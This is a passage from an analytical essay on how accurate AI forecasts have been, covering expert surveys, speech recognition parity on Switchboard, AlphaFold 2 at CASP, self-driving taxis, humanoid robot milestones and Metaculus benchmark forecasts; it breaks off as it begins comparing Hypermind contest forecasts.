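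But few milestones moved by three years, and his figures contain two different groups. Eleven milestones had medians of seven years or less in 2016. These typically moved by five years, so they stayed almost the same distance away. Fifteen had medians of exactly ten years and typically moved by only one year. By 2022 the most common median had changed from ten years to exactly five, which was the figure for 16 of the 32 milestones. Under a strict version of Platt's law, the ten-year group would still have been ten years away. A preference for round numbers explains the pattern at least as well.

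Postponing a predicted date can be reasonable. Suppose a researcher thinks a task has an 11% chance of being solved each year. The median wait is then about six years, because 0.89⁶ is roughly 0.5. If six years pass without success and the researcher learns nothing else, the median wait is still six years, so the predicted date should move six years later. This reasoning could justify some of the delay for Angry Birds or laundry, but not the delay for poker. It also assumes that six years of AI research gave no reason to expect faster progress.

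### How wording changes the forecast

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. It was 77 years later, and the gap has persisted:

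| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Rewording the question changed the forecasts by more than this 44-year difference.

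It is unclear why respondents expected full automation later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

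Asking for a probability instead of a year also makes a large difference to forecasts. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, according to Adamczewski's tabulation. But across the ten 2016 milestones that Levermore checked, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

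Articles mostly report the earlier of the two headline dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh also gave the later date, for occupations.

A third question in the 2023 survey provides a rough check on these two forecasts. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years to reach human level. That is close to the 24-year forecast for all tasks and far from the 93-year forecast for all occupations, though a typical field reaching human level is a much weaker condition than every task being automated.

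### The shift in 2023

The third survey, in October 2023, was the first after ChatGPT's release. In the 14 months since the second survey, the forecast date for all tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. Neither Platt's law, under which the forecast stays a fixed distance away, nor a fixed date fits the surveys' results well. Between 2016 and 2022, a fixed distance would have moved both dates six years later, but the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations 26 years later.

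Forecasts for the milestones changed less, moving one year earlier on average, with 21 of the 32 moving earlier and 11 later. If respondents had simply kept placing milestones the same number of years away, the forecasts would have moved about a year later, so ChatGPT and the other events of that year apparently did change people's minds. Among respondents who named years, though, the change was statistically significant at the 5% level for only seven of the 32 milestones, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

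The 2023 survey drew respondents from more publication venues, but this probably doesn't explain the shift, since those from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Even after this correction, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared were later than in the 2016 survey. The longest forecast in 2023 was 27 years, for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which AI did within about three years.

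### How much of the 2016 success was luck?

If Alexander's fixed-distance account is right, the 2016 respondents deserve little credit for their good dates. Levermore's formal scoring is the best evidence in their defence. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability forecasters gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and giving 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 2016 experts scored 0.21. A second copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 0.19, but the forecasts and rulings in Levermore's table give 0.21.

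He then compared the experts' score with the scores of altered forecasts, where a higher score is worse. If the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, their score would have risen to between 0.26 and 0.29. When he assigned their forecasts to the milestones at random, the score was 0.31. He concluded that the experts had been roughly right about the overall pace and slightly informative about which areas would move fastest. They had expected about nine milestones to be met by February 2023, and he counted ten.

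The random deal was a single, unlucky draw. The average score over all possible deals would be about 0.27, which is still worse than the experts' 0.21, so the experts did know something about the order. But a forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and gave all 32 the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts' opinions about particular milestones, which a survey of specialists is supposed to provide, therefore barely improved the score.

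The count of ten also depends heavily on the date of the scoring. According to Alexander, ChatGPT met five of the ten milestones at once. If Levermore had graded the forecasts in October 2022, he would have found only five of about nine, and the experts would have looked too optimistic. But their Brier score would have been better, at about 0.14, because they had thought three of ChatGPT's five milestones unlikely to be met so soon.

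Alexander also argues in the experts' favour that only one outcome, Angry Birds, fell outside their stated range, but few outcomes could have done so at the time. A milestone can miss the late end of its range only once its 90% year has passed, and by mid-2023 only Angry Birds, poker and the grouping of images had passed theirs. Four of the milestones still open in mid-2023 reached their 90% year in 2026: phone banking, laundry, StarCraft II and the Atari milestone with 20 minutes of practice. Any of these that AI had not achieved by then also missed the late end of its range.

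## Speech and protein structure, 2016 to 2022

Speech recognition and protein structure prediction both had public tests long before 2016, so anyone could look up how good the best systems were. Speech recognisers improved a little with almost every paper. Protein predictions barely improved for a decade, and then the best score on the hardest proteins more than doubled between 2016 and 2020.

### Human parity on Switchboard

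Researchers measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They align its transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). They then divide by N, the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "and it was too late to call him" and the program writes "in it was too late call him up". It has replaced "and", left out "to" and added "up". Three errors in eight words make an error rate of 37.5%. All errors count equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate as much as leaving out "oh".

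The standard test of conversational speech recognition used Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. A companion test, CallHome, uses calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. The best error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0% and then 6.6% within a few years. In October 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) reported 5.8% and argued that this was slightly lower than the error rate of professional transcribers.

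That claim depended on knowing how accurately people transcribe speech. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues found that its only source was a "personal communication". To get a better figure, they added the test recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without comment. One transcriber typed out each recording and a second corrected the result.

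IBM's researchers thought the new figure for human error looked too high. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful measurement. Three transcribers spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, listening several times, and a senior colleague checked their work.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
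|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best of three transcribers, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The dispute over Switchboard concerns small differences in error rates. The test has about 21,400 words, and Microsoft's system made about 21 fewer errors than its transcribers. IBM also compared its system with the best of its three transcribers. The weakest had an error rate of 5.6% even after checking, slightly higher than the machine's. Many of the remaining mistakes were trivial. The IBM system most often confused "and" with "in", while the best human transcriber most often confused a hesitation sound with "oh".

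On CallHome, however, all three of IBM's transcribers beat both companies' systems by a wide margin, even before the senior colleague checked their work. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training recordings, and that their system was very good at memorising speech patterns. By early 2017, machines appear to have roughly matched people on one familiar kind of phone call but were well behind on another.

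Anyone following the published results could have predicted parity on Switchboard. Microsoft's system improved on the team's previous one by only about 0.4 points, and IBM beat it within five months. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) shows that work on the test continued long after the argument over parity. But the 2016 survey of AI researchers didn't ask about Switchboard, so the claim that parity surprised few people rests on the trend in results, not on recorded forecasts.

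### Accents, noise and synthetic voices

Only months before Microsoft's announcement, the survey did ask about two harder speech milestones. One was to transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment as well as a ...". The other was to read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener couldn't tell the recording from a voice actor's.

The median answer was 2026 for both, but Grace and colleagues' pooled forecasts were a little earlier, at about 2024 for transcription and 2025 for reading aloud. Alexander dates transcription to 2022, four years before the median answer but only about two before the pooled forecast.

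Alexander doesn't name the system that met the transcription milestone, but in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. IBM's 2017 system had learned from about 2,000 hours, nearly all of it phone calls like those in Switchboard. Saon and colleagues blamed this narrow training for much of their system's trouble with CallHome. Whisper's training audio covered far more accents, microphones and kinds of background noise. It still made some mistakes that a human typist would rarely make, such as writing whole phrases that nobody had spoken, so 2022 is a reasonable but disputable date for the milestone.

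AI had still not met the reading milestone when Alexander graded the survey in mid-2023, though voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice, was improving quickly. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a program that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. But a cloned voice that fools a relative on a bad phone line may not fool an expert who listens to a long passage and notices the pauses and which words are stressed.

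As of December 2026, the transcription milestone has been met, earlier than forecast. Whether the reading-aloud milestone has been met depends on how strictly one applies the test. If a system passed between mid-2023 and mid-2025, it was at most two years early by the pooled forecast. If an expert can still pick out the machine, the milestone is late, but so far by less than two years. Either way, the error is small compared with those for the mathematics milestones.

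### The protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. The shape can reveal why a mutation causes disease or which drug molecule would fit a pocket on the protein's surface. The prediction problem is to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

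Since the 1990s, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently found but not yet published, and give entrants only the sequences, so nobody can look up the answers or tune a program to them. Some targets resemble proteins with known shapes, which can serve as templates. The hardest targets, in a category called free modelling, have no usable template.

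The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Training material from VIB, a Belgian life-sciences institute, explains the calculation. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible and finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

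GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction puts 40% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 98% within 8, it scores 72. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who has entered the contest, explains the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. A random prediction scores about 20. At about 50 the overall fold is roughly right, at about 70 it is accurate, and above 90 the small details are right too.

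| Contest | Best entry on the hardest targets | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years before CASP10 (2012) | Almost flat | Little |
| CASP11 (2014) | Slightly higher | Entrants began comparing related proteins |
| CASP12 (2016) | About 40 | That method started to pay off |
| CASP13 (2018) | About 58 | DeepMind entered with AlphaFold |
| CASP14 (2020) | About 87 | DeepMind entered with AlphaFold 2 |

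AlphaFold 2's most quoted score, 92.4, is its median over all targets, including easy ones. Comparing it with earlier scores for hard targets exaggerates the improvement, though the improvement is huge either way. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70, even though the organisers rated that year's targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

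The predictions were useful as well as high-scoring. Fortune (2020) reports that Andrei Lupas, one of the contest's assessors, had been trying for more than a decade to work out the last part of one protein's structure from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, he did it in half an hour.

### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

Related species have similar versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space. From about 2011, programs lined up the related sequences, found such pairs, and searched for a shape that put them in contact.

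The first AlphaFold predicted distances instead of contacts. For each pair of amino acids, a neural network assigned a probability to each range of distances. The program combined these probabilities into a kind of energy function, which was lowest when the protein's shape best fitted the predictions, then adjusted the chain step by step until the function reached a minimum. Jinbo Xu, an academic competitor, had also begun predicting distances, but his program kept only the most likely range for each pair. AlQuraishi, in his 2018 review *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, attributed about half of DeepMind's improvement to a few simple ideas like this and about half to the engineering of the network.

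DeepMind then replaced most of this design. Earlier programs had reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before passing them to the network. AlphaFold 2's network took the sequences themselves as input. It gave some sequences more weight than others, used them to improve its estimate of the protein's shape, then used that estimate to adjust the weights, and repeated the process. This let it ignore sequences that didn't belong and probably also detect patterns involving more than two positions at once.

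AlphaFold 2's network also produced the final shape itself. In the older approach, one program predicted distances and another tried to build a chain that fitted them, but this could be impossible if the distances contradicted one another. With a single network, DeepMind could train every part of the system to reduce the error in the final shape. AlQuraishi had published one of the first programs to work this way, but it used much less information about related proteins and did poorly in the 2018 contest.

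AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes found by experiment. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000. An essay on Metaculus reports that laboratories deposited 2,938 structures in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020, with roughly linear growth in between. AlphaFold 2 depended on this archive, but the archive can't explain why the leap came between 2018 and 2020, since it grew only modestly then and every other team could use it.

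### What forecasters had written about proteins

Few dated forecasts on protein structure exist, and the best come from the weeks after CASP13. AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold had brought about 1.8 times the usual progress between contests. If this faster trend continued, he wrote, the problem might count as solved in two more contests, or four years, in the limited sense of getting the overall fold right with an average score of about 85. He cautioned that the trend might not last, because it might need new ideas, the supply of new structures was not speeding up, and DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

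*Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a post by a blogger with no stake in the field, made a cruder forecast. It noted that the score had risen from 40 to about 58 and that only about two more improvements of that size would take it to 100, which would happen in 2022 at one improvement per contest. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reaching 85 would take about four years even at AlphaFold's new pace, which means 2023. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, so these forecasts were two or three years too late.

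Metaculus asked forecasters whether a breakthrough in protein structure prediction would come before 2031. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* gives the threshold as a GDT score of 90. From early 2019 forecasters put the chance above 80%, but it is hard to tell how much a breakthrough in 2020 would have surprised them because nobody asked them about that year. Six contests were due from 2020 to 2030. If each was equally likely to bring the breakthrough, an 80% chance overall implies about 24% for each, because 0.76⁶ is about 0.2. On that rough assumption, a breakthrough in 2020 has a surprisal of 2.1 bits, and the median forecast would have been 2024. The surprisal would be higher if forecasters thought the later contests more promising. Under a strict reading of the question's criteria, AlphaFold 2's result did not count as a breakthrough.

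The stronger claims of surprise rest on testimony. In its own announcement, DeepMind (2020) quotes Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, saying that the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". None of the dated forecasts is nearly that pessimistic. A doctoral researcher wrote on Blopig, a research group's blog, that nobody expected a solution so soon. The researcher had chosen the subject expecting it to need years more work.

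In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi recalls that in 2018 he did not expect scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s. He admits that he never published this expectation, so it is weaker evidence than his forecast of 85. But he had competed against DeepMind and had little reason to flatter it, and he corrected readers who credited him with foreseeing the result. When he heard, shortly before the announcement, that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. A few days later he learned that it was 92.4.

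How surprising the result was therefore depends on the accuracy required. The specialist's written forecast for a roughly correct fold was two years too late, and his remembered forecast for correct details was seven or more years too late.

Forecasters then erred in the opposite direction. In December 2021, Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) asked about the next contest. Forecasters gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance of winning, but DeepMind did not enter. The outcome has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, more than the rough estimate for AlphaFold 2 itself. The essay on Metaculus had put the chance at 40%, because its author doubted that the company would take part now that it had less to gain from the publicity. AlphaFold 2's code was public, so other entrants could use it. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*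 reports that on default settings it averaged 73 on that contest's targets. Proteins with several separately folded sections remained difficult.

### A steady trend and a sudden one

Measured in years, the forecasting errors for speech and protein structure were more alike than the fields' reputations suggest. Transcription of accented speech came two to four years early, and AlphaFold 2 came two years before AlQuraishi's published date. The difference is clearer in the scores. Each new record on Switchboard improved slightly on the last, while AlphaFold 2 reached the level AlQuraishi had expected for 2022 and went well past it in the same contest.

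Forecasters had more warning of progress on Switchboard than on CASP. Several companies and universities published similar Switchboard results, and a new record could appear within months. CASP takes place every two years, and DeepMind had entered only once before AlphaFold 2, which went from an idea to near-experimental accuracy between contests.

AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and thought the second-placed team's results in 2020 were roughly in line with that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. As with Go, the trend described most competitors fairly well, and the forecast failed because one well-funded team did much better than the trend.

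AlQuraishi offers a further explanation, which distinguishes engineering problems from scientific ones. Experts facing an engineering problem know which pieces they need and are unsure only how much effort it will take. In a scientific problem nobody knows the route, so the answer could take a year or a century. Speech recognition in 2016 fits the description of an engineering problem, since Xiong and colleagues credited their result to careful engineering of long-known kinds of network. Protein structure before AlphaFold 2 was a scientific problem, by AlQuraishi's account.

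The distinction explains his mistake but would be hard to use in advance. AlQuraishi thought that half of the first AlphaFold's gain was engineering, and later concluded that the problem had been easier in some ways than the field had thought. In 2018, a specialist could not have known whether the next step needed a new scientific idea or a better-built network.

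## Self-driving cars and household robots, 2015 to 2026

Self-driving cars are the best-known AI technology to arrive later than forecast. In AlQuraishi's terms, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, treated them as an engineering problem. "I think we have all the pieces," he said in December 2015. He expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). Fifteen months earlier, he had said it would take five or six years.

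Musk's forecast was fairly precise. He meant a car that needs no driver for a whole trip and is less likely than a person to have an accident. He expected regulatory approval to take another year in some places and five or more in others. He also knew that demonstrations can mislead. When the hacker George Hotz offered to bet that his own system could keep a car in lane from Los Angeles to San Diego, Musk declined because he suspected that Hotz could make it work on that one road but not everywhere. Musk spoke of billions of "corner cases", or unusual situations, and still expected to deal with them in two years.

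### Forecasts by companies and researchers

Musk later forecast that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York in 2017. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) concludes that he probably believed this and was not lying to raise the share price. In April 2019 he said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have driverless taxis the next year, and he promised a fleet of 1 million (*Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020*).

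Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT, was much more cautious. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts, which he has reviewed every year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Most are lower bounds, which give the earliest year something could happen. A lower bound is too pessimistic if the event comes sooner, but unlike a median forecast, it isn't too optimistic if the event comes later.

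| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015 | Commercialise its driverless cars | 2020 | On time, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Musk, 2015 | Cars that need no driver and crash less than people | End of 2017 | Late |
| Musk, 2017 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with 30 supervised cars |
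| AI researchers, 2016 | Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Arguably met in 2024 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |

Google's forecast came true in a narrow sense. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The cars can ask people in a control centre for help, so whether this counts depends on how strictly one defines "driverless". Brooks thinks a car that needs such help is not driverless. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he had ruled out before 2032, which would make him about eight years too pessimistic. But he doesn't think the service is what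 anyone was promising in 2018.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those has come true. If each executive had given the forecast date only a 50% chance, and the forecasts had been independent, 18 misses would have a surprisal of 18 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 260,000. But the forecasts clearly weren't independent, since the companies used similar technology and competed for the same investors. Brooks collected them to illustrate hype, so the list is good evidence about company leaders and weaker evidence about everyone else. The researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, most of whom worked at universities, predicted that AI would be able to drive trucks in 2027.

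### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's service is now large and still growing rapidly by most standards, though much more slowly than in 2025. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo carried 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. In November the company said it was carrying more than half a million a week. In California, where the regulator publishes monthly figures, Waymo carried about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

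In January 2026 Brooks, a sceptic, thought that Waymo had a good chance of doubling the number of cities it served from five to ten during the year. In February Waymo said that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026. With a month left it serves 15 in all, which is more than Brooks's estimate but probably too few for Waymo to reach its own, although *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists only 13 operating areas. The count also depends on whether a city must be open to the public or only to selected riders. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where the company had been carrying selected riders since earlier in the year.

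None of this shows that a driverless taxi is cheaper than one with a driver. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of the miles they drove in California last quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

### Feasible, permitted and common

A forecast about self-driving cars can be about when a leading company could build one, when regulators will allow them, or when most people will be able to use one. Grace and colleagues ask only when a company could build one in the AI Impacts surveys. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million self-driving taxis combined all three, since it depended on technology, permits and factories.

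Separating the three doesn't make the optimists right, because regulators often withhold permission when the technology falls short. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway driving in late July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into another closed stretch of freeway, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every other market. The state imposed this regulatory delay because the cars had failed at something that human drivers do routinely. The failures are also a bad sign for the 2027 truck forecast, since truck drivers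 spend much of their time on freeways.

### Why driving took longer

Rare situations are the usual explanation. Brooks describes a Waymo that came down his steep street while a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet. The car tried to squeeze past three times, and each time he walked towards it until it backed away. A human driver would have turned round. Each such situation is very unlikely, but new ones occur in a city every day, and training on ordinary traffic covers few of them.

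Failures can also cause serious harm, and a car that misjudges a pedestrian can't try again the way a chatbot can after a bad answer. Waymo tries to turn dangerous failures into minor ones by having the car stop and ask for help. Hubbard's figures for the third quarter of 2026 include 161,824 stops for remote help and 201 collisions, counting even the slightest contact. That is about 800 requests per collision, and one request about every 200 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that the cars needed help every few miles, though Hubbard's count of stops may leave out help given to a moving car.

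This solution fails when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so a fleet needs about that many miles without a death to show convincingly that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo now adds 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and at that rate would need more than a year. A company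 with a few dozen test cars in 2015 would have needed decades. Each major software update also makes the earlier miles less informative.

Lack of data explains less than one might expect. By 2015 Tesla was collecting data from every car that used its Autopilot system, and Musk counted on that data to reach full autonomy. Waymo reached it first, with a fleet of a few thousand cars.

### Laundry, Lego and a race

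The 2016 survey included three milestones for robots. Grace and colleagues give these pooled forecasts:

| Milestone | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Apparently unmet, almost 5 years late |
| Assemble any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Apparently unmet, about 2 years late |
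| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Probably feasible, about 2 years early |

Robots have been able to fold laundry for years, but not quickly. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded 50 towels without a failure, taking about 25 minutes per towel. Newer robots are far faster and can handle shirts, but Brooks judged in January 2026 that the grasping in humanoid companies' videos was still too slow to be useful. The respondents who named years had given a 90% chance that a robot would succeed by 2026, so if none does by the end of December, the surprisal is 3.3 bits. In 2023 researchers still expected a robot to succeed within ten years.

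The race went differently. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, reportedly ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, some seven minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in 12 minutes, which no person has done. Robots and people ran in separate lanes, so this was not quite the contest in the survey, but it is close enough that the milestone looks feasible. A likely reason for the difference is that robots can practise running millions of times in a simulator, as game-playing programs do. Cloth, and small parts that slip between fingers, are much harder to simulate. Sewing, folding and tidying also leave no record comparable to the text on the web, so developers have to collect examples of them with real robots or human operators, in real time. (That hands should be harder than chess is an instance of Moravec's paradox,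 the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.)

The Lego milestone also shows how reliable a robot has to be. Suppose that it places each piece correctly with probability p, that mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the model. The chance of finishing a set of n pieces is then

P = pⁿ

| Success rate per piece | 100-piece set | 1,000-piece set |
|---|---|---|
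| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that handles each piece correctly 99% of the time fails on almost two out of three sets of 100 pieces. To finish 99% of those sets, it has to cut its mistakes from one piece in 100 to one in 10,000. A demonstration with a few dozen pieces could easily miss the difference between those two error rates, which is one way that videos of successful demonstrations mislead forecasters.

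The formula underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can correct its own mistakes. A robot that notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten raises its effective success rate per piece from 99% to 99.9%, and completes 90% of the small sets. The same arithmetic applies to software agents, but recovery is harder in physical tasks because some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

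### Robots in 2026

The half-marathon shows how much robots have improved at running, but there is less sign of progress in useful work. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that many leaders of humanoid-robot companies thought the field was overhyped. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work".

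Safety standards are a further obstacle. They require industrial robots to have a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on whoever is standing nearby. Brooks's former company had a similar problem with robot arms, and solved it with a circuit that made unpowered motors act as brakes. He thinks something similar might work for falling robots, but nobody has invented it yet.

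Brooks is the best-informed sceptic, having sold thousands of factory robots, though he has long been committed to a different approach. In January he listed things humanoid robots still couldn't do, such as get up after a fall, recharge themselves or walk safely near people. Companies that planned to put them in homes meant to have a remote worker operate them. He also wrote that the robots had not demonstrated any practical work, and he did not count dance routines. He argues that developers are collecting the wrong data to teach robots dexterity, and predicts that the hands of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

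The head of one humanoid company, by contrast, has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Whether that forecast comes true will depend on what counts as a "humanoid", and Brooks expects the word to eventually include robots with wheels and simple grippers. Similarly, in 2018 "self-driving car" meant a private car that could take its owner anywhere, but it now usually means a taxi that operates in certain cities.

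## Language models and benchmark forecasts, 2019 to 2023

Forecasts about language models are easier to check than forecasts about robots, because researchers test the models on fixed sets of exam questions and publish the scores, while words such as "humanoid" keep changing their meaning. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) could also answer some questions they had never seen, and within a year or two forecasters were being paid to predict how well later models would do on exams.

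### The Metaculus tournament

The largest early collection of such forecasts is the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts had no detectable bias overall, but Prieto found errors in opposite directions when he separated the questions by category. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

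The underestimate of benchmark scores is a more useful finding than the contrast with the other categories. Prieto suggests the contrast could mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but he also gives reasons to doubt this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in a given six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

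The forecasts were also poor by Metaculus's standards. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero, and higher is better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions on the site with numerical answers. The scale is logarithmic, so this gap means forecasters on the rest of the site put roughly three or four times as much probability near the right answer, relative to an even spread. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than an even spread.

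Some of the gap may come from how people wrote the questions, since an evenly spread forecast is easy to beat when the range is very wide. Prieto suggests that the AI questions were harder, or that they attracted less careful forecasting despite the prizes. Participants in an earlier, smaller Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, did better. They were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and they averaged 1.766 with no sign of bias, though on only 11 numerical questions.

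Longer time horizons and fewer forecasters apparently didn't make the tournament forecasts worse. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that took less than one, and no less accurate on questions with 25 forecasters than on those with 100. Last-minute results don't explain the largest errors either, since Prieto found no case in which a paper had broken the record just before the deadline.

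### Four benchmarks and one group of forecasters

The Hypermind contest allows a cleaner comparison between kinds of AI, because one group of paid forecasters predicted four benchmarks at the same time, for the same date. Two of the benchmarks test language models and two test computer vision. Steinhardt compared the contestants' central forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the best published scores:

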